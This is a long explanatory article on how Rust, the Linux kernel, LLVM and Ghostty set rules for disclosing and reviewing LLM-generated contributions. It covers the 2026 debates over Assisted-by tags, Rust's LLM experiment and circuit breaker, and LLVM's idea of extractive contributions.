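People in the Rust community cared about first drafts before the policy existed. In March 2026 a project member published a post about Rust's challenges on the official blog, explained that an LLM had written the first draft, and retracted the post the next day.

### The example patch, edited and rewritten

All 40 lines of program code in the example patch count as LLM-created, including the 25 that the contributor rewrote by hand. So do the 120 lines of tests, because Rust, unlike GCC, has no exemption for tests. She can submit the code only under the conditions of the experiment. The description breaks the rules even though the model worked from her notes, but she can fix that in a minute by posting the notes. The Rust Project's contributor guide, *Writing code with LLMs*, also requires her to write the commit messages herself.

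Now suppose she closes the agent's version and rewrites the whole patch from memory the next day. The policy allows people to have an LLM generate possible solutions, learn from them and then write "something from scratch in your own style". It lists this as private use, which needs no disclosure. If she has a good memory, the lines might be the same ones she would have reached by editing. The edited version needs a volunteer reviewer, a label and a disclosure, while the rewritten one goes into the ordinary queue.

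mskala would see nothing contradictory in treating identical lines differently, but the difference tells a reviewer very little in this case. The model chose how to fix the bug both times. Rewriting does force a contributor to go through the code line by line, which is worth something if she didn't understand it before, but this contributor already did. The guide also asks people to disclose whether they used the LLM "to implement the idea or to come up with it". Someone who rewrites a model's solution from memory took the idea from the model, and the policy lets her keep quiet about it.

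An origin test doesn't have to set how many edits are enough, since no number of them changes the result, but the boundary between editing and starting again is still blurred. A contributor who starts again might look back at the agent's version once to check a variable name, or remember one awkward condition word for word. With a five-line fix, writing from memory and retyping are practically the same.

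The policy is less clear when a programmer types a clumsy 40-line fix and asks a model to rewrite it. She created the first version, and the summary permits using an LLM to "refine". But the definition covers text "generated by an LLM", and most of the wording would now be the model's. If the first draft always decided the matter, anyone could escape the restrictions by typing a bad one. Under the guide, an LLM may privately review a disclosure but may not draft or rewrite it, and a reviewer would be sensible to treat heavily rewritten code similarly.

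### Trivial changes

The policy defines a change as trivial if "there is no other way to write" it, or if the other ways are nearly identical. Its examples are typo fixes, links, replacing a word with a synonym, and type signatures for a trait implementation. A trait is a list of functions that a type must provide to implement it, and a signature states what a function takes and returns. The trait determines these signatures, so any two programmers would write them almost identically.

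The idea is close to the exception Bonzini proposed for QEMU in 2025, for changes that could reasonably be written only one way. Rust's teams also drew on copyright law, including the requirement that a work show some originality and the US Supreme Court's ruling that Google's copying of Java declarations was fair use.

This test gives very different results from a line count. A trait with 30 functions needs 30 signatures, which would exceed QEMU's proposed limit of 20 lines but are all trivial under Rust's test. A single new condition in the compiler may not be trivial, because the programmer could have chosen another condition or put the check elsewhere. The 40 lines of program code in the example patch would almost certainly fail, as would a version half as long.

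This definition fits the reason for the policy better than a number does, because a model can't make a bad choice when it has no choices to make. It is harder to apply, because a contributor has to consider whether the change could have been written another way. The synonym example also shows how trivial changes can add up. Replacing one word is trivial, but a model that replaces most of the words in a paragraph has rewritten it. The policy addresses this only by warning of the need for caution with pull requests that consist solely of trivial changes.

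Trivial changes are exempt from the ban on LLM-created documentation, but contributors still have to disclose them. This also applies to autocompletion, because the policy doesn't distinguish between a chat window and an editor.

### The experiment with AI-written code

As an experiment, Rust accepts other LLM-created code that meets five conditions. The teams intend to use the experiment as evidence for later rules.

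- It is pre-arranged: the person who will review the patch has agreed beforehand to review LLM-created code.
- It is non-critical, meaning that it is extremely unlikely to damage Rust's soundness, the guarantee that ordinary Rust code can't corrupt memory. Changes to internal checking tools are probably fine, and changes to the trait system are probably not.
- Its quality is at least that of other code in the project.
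- It is well tested, with tests for every unusual case that the author or reviewer can think of. If that part of the code has no test suite, the author must write one or close the pull request.
- It is well reviewed, and both author and reviewer commit to understanding it fully.

So contributors must pass an understanding test as well as the origin test. The contributor in the example would pass the first easily. She would still need a reviewer, and if she fixed a bug in the trait system, her patch would probably fail because of its location.

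A newcomer is unlikely to know any reviewers, so the guide sends her to a chat channel, #llm-mentoring, to describe her experience and the problem she wants to work on. Issues labelled as easy are the usual first step into the project, but she may not use an LLM to write code for them because they exist to teach people. Mentors can point her to other work instead.

Members of the Rust organisation are exempt from the non-critical condition, though the policy strongly discourages them from using the exemption. Nelson's announcement describes the exemption more narrowly, as being for anyone who is "already a domain expert". The Rust Project's matching guide for reviewers, *Reviewing with LLMs*, calls for both membership and experience in the area. It also sensibly suggests refusing LLM-generated code wherever "wrong code does not look wrong".

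The policy also limits the overall share of LLM-created pull requests. If they make up more than half of those merged in a six-week window, the length of Rust's release cycle, maintainers must stop merging new LLM-created ones for at least ten days and until the share falls below 50 percent. The teams call this a circuit breaker and want the pause to start a discussion about whether people who choose not to use LLMs still have a place in the project.

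A pause would probably be short. If merges are spread evenly over the window and human-written ones continue at the same rate, a 55 percent share of LLM-created merges would drop below half after about eight days, as the older ones left the window, so the ten-day minimum would apply. A 60 percent share would take about two weeks. Maintainers can't count LLM use that contributors don't disclose, so a rise in hidden use would make the breaker less likely to trip. The limit also applies to pull requests, not lines, so a very large LLM-created change counts the same as a small one.

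### Rules that nobody can fully enforce

The policy states that many of its clauses are unenforceable. Its goal is "to remove plausible deniability", so that people have to choose between following the rules and knowingly breaking them. It cites an essay on money laundering as background. Banks ask customers where their money comes from, even though criminals can lie, partly because a false answer gives investigators something definite to prove.

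Rust's pull request form includes the question "Did you use an LLM?" A reviewer may close the pull request if the author deleted the question without answering it. An author who falsely answers "no" can't later claim not to have known the rule. The question works much like OpenJDK's tick box, except that a truthful "yes" doesn't necessarily get the patch rejected.

Lying about LLM use is the only violation that the policy treats as a breach of the project's code of conduct. The first offense brings a warning, and repeating it can lead to a ban. Reviewers and moderators decide how to handle other violations. For minor ones, the policy recommends telling the author exactly what to change. Harassing someone for using an LLM is also against the rules, even if that use was banned.

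Nelson calls disclosure a bright-line rule, and it mostly is. Whether a model wrote some public text is a question of fact, so moderators can identify a violation from what a person did and consider intent only when choosing a response. The conditions for LLM-created code are standards, because deciding what "high-quality" means requires judgement.

Contributors have to disclose the extent and purpose of their LLM use, but the guide says the project doesn't care which model they used. One of its good examples is from someone who wrote three commits by hand and then had an LLM review them, which led to the removal of an unused field. The guide gives the automatic "Generated with Claude Code" message and a "Co-authored-by:" trailer naming a model as bad examples because neither tells a reviewer what the model did.

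Reviewers have no duty to look for undisclosed use. According to the policy, "It's not your job to play detective" and "style is not evidence". People who speak English as a second language, neurodivergent people and people who over-explain are the most likely to be falsely accused. A reviewer with doubts should report the patch privately to the moderators instead of accusing anyone in public.

The reviewers' guide partly undercuts this advice. It lets reviewers close a patch if it is "obviously" LLM-created and the author didn't disclose this. One of the signs it lists is a description that states exactly which tests the author ran, but careful people write those too. A description that doesn't match the code is a better sign, and also a good reason to close a patch whoever wrote it.

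### RFC 3959 and honesty over purity

A rival proposal would have covered the whole Rust organisation. On 4 May a contributor posted *Project-wide LLM policy* (clarfonthey, 2026) as Rust request for comments (RFC) 3959. RFCs are the formal proposals the project uses to make large decisions. The proposal's slogan was "honesty over purity". Contributors could use LLMs in substantial ways if they disclosed it, and each team would decide how much LLM-generated code to accept. Honest contributors would face nothing worse than a maintainer rejecting their patch.

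clarfonthey was responding to LLM users, some of them team members, who had said that they might hide their use for fear of the consequences. Concealment leaves maintainers to accuse people on suspicion. The proposal suggests a gentler opening, asking a contributor what her thought process was instead of whether she used an LLM. One commenter wanted moderators to be able to act on a first lie, and clarfonthey replied that they already had broad discretion and tended to be lenient with outsiders and stricter with team members, who should know better.

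By 19 May the proposal had changed to forbid all non-trivial LLM use, with a few exceptions such as reviewed comments. The reasons were mainly ethical. clarfonthey wrote that things had only got worse since the first draft, and cited Anthropic's decision to use a data centre in Memphis whose gas turbines pollute the air nearby. The penalty for honest users was unchanged, but they had much less incentive to be honest. Disclosing substantial use might still have led to a merge under the first version, but would normally lead to refusal under the second. The policy Rust adopted keeps some of the original incentive, since contributors must disclose LLM use to join the experiment.

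The adopted policy also depends on who wrote the first version, while clarfonthey's proposal depends on whether the model had any creative input. Under the proposal, a person who lets an LLM generate code in the background and learns from it would have to explain how she avoided using it. The adopted policy requires no such explanation, so the proposal deals better with the rewrite from memory, although the only evidence would be the contributor's own account.

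clarfonthey kept terms such as "trivial" deliberately vague, because a checklist always has gaps and people look for them. Nelson's policy contains long lists but asks people to judge anything unlisted "in the spirit" of its summary. For a newcomer who wants to know whether she may post a model's summary of a discussion, the lists are far more useful.

The proposal by clarfonthey was still open in mid-June. Around then, a member suggested a committee of four or five people with differing views to write LLM rules for the whole project, according to the Rust Project's *Program management update* (2026). The committee did not exist when the August policy came out, and Rust still had no project-wide rule. If the committee is formed, its rules will take precedence.

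### Dictation, autocompletion and translation

In the official discussion thread, *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a programmer with repetitive strain injury in both wrists asked whether the policy banned dictation software that uses an LLM to correct misheard words. The reply was that the policy doesn't mention speech-to-text, and that Nelson's side would consider it allowed without disclosure. Another participant distinguished software that transcribes speech from software that guesses what the speaker meant and substitutes a different variable. An origin test handles dictation well because the speaker composed the sentence, even though the model produces every character on the screen. Still, people who depend on such software shouldn't have to search a forum for the answer, and that is the only place it appears.

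The same programmer used autocompletion to save keystrokes. Strictly, the policy requires disclosure even for trivial completions, though the person who replied conceded that this was "probably overboard" and could change. Other participants explained that a general exemption would be risky because GitHub Copilot's completion can fix a typo but can also suggest whole blocks of code or edits across several functions. A rule that exempted only completions the programmer already had in mind would suit people with injured wrists, but nobody else could check whether a completion qualified. clarfonthey's proposal does roughly the same thing by ignoring basic completion altogether.

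For people who don't write English easily, the policy allows machine translation with disclosure but discourages posting only the translation. A contributor can post the original next to it so that someone who knows the language can correct mistakes. Nelson adds that people may write in their own language. Readers complained about the machine translation in Rust's 2022 and 2023 surveys. The arrangement works for short messages, but a discussion in several languages takes more effort from everyone else. The policy is also unclear about a person who writes in imperfect English and has a model correct it. She wrote the first version, so the text should pass the origin test, but readers may take the polished result for a model's work. clarfonthey's proposal explicitly allows copy-editing.

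The angriest objection came from a contributor who had made more than 100 pull requests to the repository over more than a decade. This person says that LLMs have improved the quality of those contributions, but that the policy now sends them to a "slop" queue and their author to a mentoring channel. The complaint is partly fair, because an origin test ignores a contributor's record, which is often the best evidence a reviewer has. But reviewers who dislike LLM-generated code are volunteers too, and nobody can oblige them to read it. Someone replied in the thread, asking the contributor to hold off on using LLMs to create code while the project experiments.

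A simpler rule would have avoided this dispute. *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo* (Rudra, 2026) contrasts Rust's approach with that of NetworkManager, which handles network connections on most Linux desktops. NetworkManager adopted a short policy in the same month. Contributors may not send a patch that they can't explain or haven't built and tested themselves, and they must write their own commit messages and descriptions. Under these rules, the example patch would need only a new description and a test run, and an experienced LLM user would have no special queue to join. But NetworkManager's maintainers have to find out in review whether each contributor understands the code, and Rust's teams wanted to know more before they spent time on a review.

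### Results so far

To learn from the experiment, reviewers label LLM-created pull requests "ai-assisted", and the project collects them in a private chat channel open to all members of the Rust organisation. The teams want to know whether people are doing useful things with LLMs, learning, and coming back with more patches. The last question is the easiest to answer with numbers, and it is directly relevant to Cro's bet at Zig that most LLM users won't become lasting contributors.

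No results appear to be public yet. The labels will miss people who don't disclose their LLM use, and those who do may be unusually careful, so a good record among labelled patches wouldn't show that Rust could safely relax the conditions for everyone. A reply in the discussion thread also mentioned a planned survey to ask maintainers and recent contributors for more detailed opinions than whether they are for or against LLMs.

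## The Linux kernel: labelling AI help

Rust's teams will learn only about the LLM use that contributors disclose, which may be a small part of the total, judging by the Linux kernel's experience. The kernel has no general ban on AI-written code and no size limit, as long as a person takes responsibility for every patch. For about eight months of 2026, contributors were also asked in the documentation to record AI help in an "Assisted-by:" trailer. By October about one patch in ten carried the trailer, and the maintainers agreed to drop the requirement. Contributors should still disclose substantial AI help, but in their own words.

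### How the tag came about

In July 2025 Sasha Levin, a kernel developer who works at Nvidia, posted patches to add configuration for AI coding assistants to the kernel. One of them, a one-line correction to a documentation file, credited Claude in a "Co-developed-by:" trailer. That trailer is a poor fit for a model because it normally names a human co-author, who must also sign off on the patch. Other developers suggested "Assisted-by:" instead.

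Some developers disliked any permanent label. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, wanted AI use mentioned below the line of three dashes in an emailed patch. When a maintainer applies the patch, Git keeps the text above that line as the commit message and discards the comments below it. Kicinski thought the information mattered only during review and became "just free advertising" afterwards (quoted in Gilbert, 2025, *Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel*).

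Another proposal that month was to disclose tools with a standard tag. In the discussion, Konstantin Ryabitsev, who looks after the kernel's mailing lists and Git servers, was open to a standard footer in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. People could then search for it in the list archives. Kees Cook, who works on kernel security, asked what automation would ever use a fixed trailer, and preferred plain prose.

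The senior maintainers discussed AI tools at the Maintainers Summit in Tokyo at the end of 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over it, doubted that disclosure needed its own tag. Levin offered to write down the agreement but did not promise enforcement.

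Levin's first draft, *README: add AI Coding Assistants section* (2025), put the rules in the README, the kernel's main introductory file. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, feared that they would grow to dominate a file meant for people. Levin moved them to a separate document and left a note in the README, headed "CRITICAL", instructing any LLM to read it. Corbet said he would apply the patch if nobody objected strongly, and a few weeks later he reported that nobody had.

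In January Lorenzo Stoakes, a memory-management maintainer, asked for stronger language against "slop", meaning careless AI output. Torvalds answered that documentation would never stop people who send slop, because they don't label it. He wanted the text to treat AI as a tool and take no side in the wider argument. He merged the document in February, and it had shipped with Linux 7.0 by April. At first the kernel's patch checker, *checkpatch*, warned about a "non-standard signature" and reported an invalid email address when a contributor added the tag correctly. Levin proposed a correction in March.

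### Who answers for the patch

*AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by:" line, because only people can certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. This goes further than the DCO, which doesn't require anyone to have read the code.

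The kernel's rule is weakest on licensing. Kernel code has to be compatible with version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), a copyleft licence, but careful review doesn't reveal copied code, as Bonzini noted at QEMU. So for copied code, the rule mostly determines who is responsible if something goes wrong.

Part of the document is written for AI tools. An assistant that finds a bug must try to build a reproducer, a small program that triggers it, and must stop if the bug isn't real. Otherwise it must write a fix, because an assistant that can find a bug can nearly always fix it. It must then test the fix, state plainly what it could not test, and leave the sending to a person. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. Bennée later asked QEMU's bug reporters for much the same thing. Agents will follow these steps only if they read them, and the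 Peking University researchers found that agents rarely open such files unprompted.

### When contributors need not disclose

A separate document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, covers disclosure in more detail. Kernel developer Dave Hansen drafted it in November 2025. In *Documentation: Provide guidelines for tool-generated content*, he explained that it only clarified what the community had expected for years. Researchers who sent patches, for example, already had to describe their tools. The guidelines therefore apply to any tool, with or without AI, that creates "a meaningful amount" of a contribution.

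| No disclosure needed | Disclosure expected |
|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar fixes | A new function from a chatbot |
| Completion of names, common boilerplate or trivial patterns | A file that a coding assistant first wrote and a person cleaned up by hand |
| Mechanical changes, such as renaming a variable | Changes made by a script for Coccinelle, a tool that rewrites code by pattern |
| Automatic reformatting | A commit message that AI wrote, or that someone translated from another language |

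Even for the uses in the left column, contributors should consider whether a reviewer would want to know, and they should disclose the use when in doubt. If a tool found the bug, the commit message should mention it.

The guidelines suggest that contributors name the tools they used, identify the parts of the patch the tools affected and describe the tests. If a short set of prompts produced most of the code, the contributor should include them. After a longer session, she should summarise them. Maintainers may then treat the patch like any other, ask for extra testing, give it lower priority or reject it. They may also suggest a better prompt instead of specific code changes, which is a sensible use of a reviewer's time if the contributor is going to give the comments to a model anyway.

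The guidelines also require contributors to understand everything they submit well enough to defend it. Maintainers may reject a series of patches without detailed review if its author can't.

### How much help needed a tag

While the tag existed, three kernel documents covered AI help, each with a different threshold for disclosure. *AI Coding Assistants* called for the tag whenever AI tools "contribute" to development, and *Submitting patches* called for it after the use of "any sort of advanced coding tool". The guidelines on generated content applied only when the amount was meaningful. A developer who had a model rename a variable throughout a file had nothing to disclose under the guidelines, but she had used an advanced coding tool, so *Submitting patches* called for the tag. *AI Coding Assistants* and the guidelines did not link to each other until Stoakes added the links on 22 July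 2026.

In the July discussion, a developer asked what level of assistance "crosses the bar" and offered a scale of examples. The scale started with a patch that a model had written from a single prompt, followed by one that a model had written and a person had carefully reviewed. Nobody could have told from the documents alone where on this scale the duty began.

Contributors could list specialised analysis programs such as sparse and smatch, which look for errors in C code, but not "basic development tools" such as compilers and editors. An editor with a built-in language model is hard to place in either group. Mauro Carvalho Chehab, a maintainer of the kernel's media code, saw no difference between tagging an LLM and tagging smatch, the compiler or his favourite search engine. He only wanted a patch that passed his review.

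The comparison works for tools that only check code, but less well for tools that write it. A reviewer can rerun a Coccinelle script to check whether it produces the same change. She can't reproduce a change from a model's name, or reliably even from its prompts, so she has to judge the code itself and may reasonably want to know that a model wrote it.

### The dispute over model names

The original tag named the agent and the model version, as in the documentation's example, "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner, who maintains much of the kernel's filesystem code, proposed in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) that contributors write only "Assisted-by: LLM". He was irritated that the kernel's history had become a free advertising platform for AI companies. He also saw no use for the model names apart from publishing statistics.

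Brauner would have preferred no disclosure requirement. He wrote that most people other than core contributors already ignored it, and he worried that the details introduced an undefined legal status. The short tag was his compromise, since it would still alert reviewers who wanted to look harder at AI-assisted work. The next day, he suggested dropping the kernel-wide rule and letting each subsystem (a part of the kernel with its own maintainers) set its own.

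If a model version turned out to make a characteristic mistake, recording its name could help developers search the history for patches it had helped to write. The search would find only patches whose authors had named the model accurately, and it would identify whole patches, not the lines the model wrote. This seems a small benefit for a permanent list of product names. Theodore Ts'o, who maintains one of the main Linux filesystems, also opposed requiring model names.

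Jeff Layton, another filesystem developer, went further than Brauner. On 2 July he posted *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), which would have deleted the tag. He argued that the data from the tag were "flawed at best" and that nobody had explained why the project wanted them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, asked him not to remove it. He said the tag already helped him with many patches in his own areas, and he expected it to help more. He could ask if he suspected that someone had left it off, he said, and a person who lied would be to blame. A month later, Rust's teams gave nearly the same reason for their disclosure question.

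Layton replied that he didn't feel strongly about keeping the tag, but that its intended use should determine its format. The possible uses do need different information. Before reading a patch, a reviewer wants to know how its author used AI. Someone studying the spread of AI tools needs a uniform label in the permanent history. A developer tracing a fault would ideally know which lines a model had written, which neither version of the tag recorded.

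Developers mentioned reviewing more than any other use, and several concluded that the tag should describe the work the model did. One suggested adding a graded comment after the tag, ranging from "translate commit message" through "generate some test cases" to an admission of having no clue what the patch did. Ryabitsev had already set up his agent to add a note reading "design, codegen, tests". Bonzini's "AI-used-for:" trailer at QEMU follows the same idea.

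One participant pointed out that information for reviewers doesn't have to be in a trailer. A cover letter has room for more nuance and doesn't clutter the commit message. Another answered that a standard tag is much clearer and easier to search for than "vague paragraphs". Laurent Pinchart, who works on camera drivers, wanted the disclosure kept out of the Git history. He cited Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers. Its contributors must disclose AI help but may not use "Assisted-by:" or list an AI tool as co-author.

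Chehab thought maintainers could recognise bad AI patches without a label. He joked that the patch descriptions read as if a former literature professor had just started work as a junior programmer. He proposed teaching Sashiko, the kernel's AI review bot, to flag such patches. This would catch careless work, which a maintainer can reject anyway, but would rarely catch a patch that its author had edited well. Rust's warning that style is not evidence applies here too.

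### Maintainers who removed the tag

Corbet was ready to apply Brauner's change but uneasy about setting policy alone. On 22 July, in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026), he asked the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, where the document had originated, whether it agreed. He also reported that at least one maintainer was removing "Assisted-by:" tags from patches before applying them, and asked whether the shorter tag would be enough to end this practice, which seemed to undermine the whole policy.

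Maintainers can remove a tag disclosing AI help because they finish the commit message when they apply a patch. By then the reviewer has seen the tag, which is its main purpose. But people who read the history later can't tell whether a contributor disclosed AI help or hid it. Removing tags also makes any count of them in the history too low, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Several developers approved Corbet's patch, and the September text of *AI Coding Assistants* had the new form, "Assisted-by: LLM". Naming analysis tools remained optional. The compromise gave the critics of model names what they wanted and preserved Kroah-Hartman's signal, but it lasted about two months.

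### One patch in ten

Torvalds jokingly blamed AI for an unusually large test version of Linux 7.3 in September. The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* noted that the kernel's "Assisted-by:" tags could have settled the question, but nobody had published a count of them. LWN published one the following month. By the seventh test version, Linux 7.3 had taken in a record 18,533 changes, of which 1,884, about 10 percent, had the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports these figures along with a guess by Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, that about 90 percent of contributors now use LLMs.

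The two numbers aren't directly comparable. Airlie was estimating the share of people who use the tools at all, which would include someone who asks a chatbot one question a month. Many of the untagged patches may have needed no tag, and maintainers had removed the tags from others. Even so, a gap that wide is hard to explain without a lot of missing disclosures. Developers said that some contributors had never read the rule, while others knew it but didn't disclose, partly because they feared a backlash against LLM users.

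At the Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October, Corbet told his colleagues to enforce the requirement or drop it. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed of using the tools and worried that a compulsory tag would scare them off. Shuah Khan, another maintainer, still found the tag useful. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested a "Not-assisted-by:" tag, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. His reasoning is close to Cro's bet on people at Zig, but falsely adding a voluntary tag would be even easier than omitting a disclosure of AI use.

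The summit agreed to drop the tag, and the next day Levin posted a patch to remove it. Kroah-Hartman now supported the removal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The tag was useful to him only if people used it. Once most AI-assisted patches lacked it, reviewers could no longer assume that an untagged patch was hand-written, and contributors who disclosed their AI use drew extra scrutiny to their patches.

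Pinchart still wanted the kernel to state its expectations about AI, even if some people would ignore them. Torvalds replied sarcastically on 13 October that Pinchart should give up compilers and text editors and write in assembly language. He refused to make "stupid rules" about which tools people may use, and said that what matters is whether they understand their code. This only partly addressed Pinchart's request for disclosure, which a project can require without forbidding any tool, as the kernel's own guidelines do.

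AI is also increasingly used to review patches. Kicinski announced in August that he had secured a budget to review patches with Meta's models, according to Posch (2026) in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. Reviewers run several models on each patch to filter out false problems. If every patch is reviewed this way, a tag that marks some for extra care matters less.

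### What the history no longer records

The maintainers at the summit still wanted to know how contributors had made their patches, and suggested explaining this in the cover letter. The November copy of *AI Coding Assistants* has no section on attribution, and its bug-fixing procedure no longer includes an instruction for agents to add a tag. The rules on sign-offs and responsibility are unchanged. Levin's patch also did not change the guidelines on generated content, so the duty to disclose a meaningful amount of AI content appears to remain.

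LPAR's critical blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) argues that developers will no longer be able to tell whether LLM-generated code caused a defect. The loss is small, since the tag had been missing from most of the patches it was meant for. The information may still exist in cover letters, which the list archives keep, but a developer has to look it up patch by patch.

The post's larger claim is that without records of which parts are AI-generated, nobody can enforce the GPL on Linux in the United States. Poor records make it harder to register copyright, but the tag would not have helped much, because it covered whole patches rather than specific lines. Most of the kernel also predates these tools, and its authors' rights in that code don't depend on how new patches are labelled. The argument will get stronger as AI-written code replaces more of the old code.

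### Labelling the example patch

Kernel maintainers would consider the example patch under any version of the kernel's rules, but the rules on what its author had to write changed twice in 2026. The agent's name and version in the table are invented.

| Text in force | Label for the example patch | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| Original document, from February 2026 | Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:2.1 | Commit message |
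| Simplified version, in force by September | Assisted-by: LLM | Commit message |
| After the October decision | A few sentences of her own | Cover letter, or below the three dashes |

All three versions also require her own "Signed-off-by:" line. The first two labels would not have changed if she had asked a model for one test, or if an agent had written everything and she had not read it.

The guidelines on generated content give her better directions. Their example of a file that an assistant wrote and a person cleaned up is very close to her 40 lines of program code, so she should disclose the agent's part in all of them, including the 25 she rewrote. Like Rust's test, this one depends on where the code came from, but it requires her to add a sentence instead of putting her contribution in a separate queue. The 120 lines of tests and the description also need a mention, but autocompletion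 doesn't if it supplied only names and routine patterns.

She could write: "A coding agent wrote the first version of the fix and the tests. I rewrote 25 of the 40 lines of the fix and left the tests unchanged. A model drafted the commit message from my notes." She should also summarize her prompts and explain how she tested the fix. A maintainer who reads this knows to check the tests most carefully and can ask her about them.

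What happens to the patch then depends on the subsystem. Chehab would presumably review it like any other, but another maintainer could reject it because of the note, and the guidelines allow both. If a maintainer accepts it, Git will keep the contributor's name and sign-off but not the note. A developer who finds a fault in the agent's 15 unchanged lines years later will have to look up the original email to learn where they came from.

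## LLVM and Ghostty: judging the contributor instead of the code

Torvalds cares whether contributors understand their code, not which tools they used to write it. The LLVM project, which develops compiler components used by Clang, Swift and Rust, made that idea central to a written policy in January 2026. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program (the window in which people type commands), adopted a similar rule the same month. In February they also began deciding which newcomers may send patches.

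### LLVM's human in the loop

LLVM contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything a model generated before asking another person to look at it. They should be confident that reviewing the patch is "a good use of scarce maintainer time", and they must be able to answer questions about it. The same rules cover design proposals, bug reports, security reports and comments on other people's patches.

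Contributors should also label work that contains "substantial amounts" of tool-generated content, for example with an "Assisted-by:" trailer. LLVM's maintainers say the label is meant to help reviewers, not to track which parts of LLVM a model wrote. This settles the label's purpose before contributors can argue about it, as kernel developers did in July. The policy doesn't define "substantial," but a contributor's wrong guess matters less when the label is only meant to prepare a reviewer.

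The policy bans agents that act in the project's spaces without a person's approval, such as the @claude agent on GitHub. Review bots may not publish comments that nobody has checked, but a reviewer can use one and pass on the comments she agrees with.

LLVM also forbids using AI tools to fix issues labeled "good first issue". Maintainers set aside these small, non-urgent jobs so that newcomers can learn the codebase, and automating them defeats that purpose. Because anyone can see the label, this rule comes closest to a bright line in the policy. LLVM's maintainers object to "fully automating" the fix, but the rule's wording would also forbid a beginner from asking a chatbot what an error message means and then writing the fix herself, which is a good way to learn.

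### Extractive contributions

LLVM justifies its rules by the time reviews take. It borrows the idea of an "extractive" contribution from *Working in Public*, Nadia Eghbal's book about open source. A contribution is extractive if the effort of reviewing and merging it is greater than the benefit to the project's maintainers. A patch that someone prompted a model to write in ten minutes is extractive if a maintainer then spends two hours working out that it is wrong. LLVM's "golden rule" is that a contribution should be worth more than the time it takes to review.

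The definition of an extractive contribution doesn't mention AI, so a hand-typed patch can be extractive too. A model's patch can be well worth having if it comes with something that makes it easy to check. One of LLVM's examples of good practice is a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that verifies whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's behaviour. A reviewer who has the proof doesn't need to trust the author nearly as much.

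LLVM's maintainers used to review nearly any change a stranger sent, because sending one showed interest and the person might stay. They still want such people, and the project automatically greets newcomers on their first pull request and grants commit access fairly freely. Cro's argument for Zig's ban also starts from the hope of finding long-term contributors, but LLVM's maintainers concluded that they could discourage careless AI use while still allowing careful use.

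A maintainer who thinks a patch breaks the policy pastes a standard reply saying that the pull request doesn't appear to comply with the rules on tool-generated content and that the project needs a further reason to review it. The author can then make the patch smaller or simpler, or show that it is more useful than it looked. If the discussion doesn't resolve the problem, maintainers add the label "extractive" so that other reviewers can work on something else, and moderators may eventually lock the conversation.

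The reply saves a tired volunteer from writing a refusal, which is the main burden of applying a standard. But the author doesn't learn from it what is wrong with her patch, and its opening implies that she used AI, which will annoy anyone who wrote a poor patch by hand. The "extractive" label avoids that problem because it describes the work a patch makes for reviewers, not how it was made. LLVM concedes that usefulness and complexity are "impossible to weigh objectively" and leaves the decision to maintainers.

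Other projects have adopted this approach. The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, a tool that bundles JavaScript files, repeats LLVM's wording almost exactly. Google Benchmark, a library for timing code, requires contributors to be able to argue constructively for their changes, and its *AI usage* rules exclude "AI said so" as an argument.

### How the drafts changed

LLVM's developer policy already had a short passage that allowed AI tools, asked contributors to label substantial use and reminded them of their copyright duties. In the autumn of 2025, Reid Kleckner, an LLVM developer, proposed a fuller policy titled "start small, no slop". Much of it came from a draft by the Linux distribution Fedora, and that draft made contributors responsible for whatever they submitted.

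Kleckner posted a substantially different version in December, after developers had discussed the first one in several meetings. He had cut most of the Fedora text because "owning" a contribution was too vague. He replaced it with two duties that people could carry out, reviewing the model's output and being ready to answer questions about it. He did not want contributors to have to tell reviewers that they didn't know the answer because an LLM had done the work. He kept the advice to start small as guidance for newcomers, who are to begin with changes they fully understand.

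The change was an improvement because a reviewer can ask the contributor questions before merging. Ownership establishes whom to blame after something goes wrong, which a DCO sign-off already does.

### Ghostty's three steps

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, uses AI himself. SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* describes him sending new bug reports to an agent most mornings for a first look, which helps 10 to 20 percent of the time. He has also reviewed hundreds of AI-generated pull requests.

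In August 2025 Hashimoto added a disclosure rule to Ghostty's instructions for contributors. They had to disclose any AI use in a pull request and describe its extent, except for completions of single keywords or short phrases. He presented this as a courtesy to reviewers, who need to know how closely to read. He was happy to help a beginner improve a weak patch, but didn't want to spend that effort on a chatbot's output.

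Disclosure warned reviewers but didn't reduce what they had to read, and in January 2026 Ghostty adopted stricter terms. Its *AI Usage Policy* requires contributors to disclose "all AI usage in any form", name the tool and state the extent of its use. They must "fully understand all code", and anyone who can't explain what their changes do "without the aid of AI tools" should not contribute. A person must also review and edit AI-written text before posting it in an issue or discussion. The developer hongminhee, who admired the policy, summarised two further conditions for AI-generated pull requests: they may only address issues that the maintainers have accepted, and people must have tested them fully. Maintainers are exempt because they have earned the project's trust.

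The rule about accepted issues probably saves maintainers the most time. They can enforce it by looking for an issue number, and it ensures that somebody wanted the change before anyone generated it.

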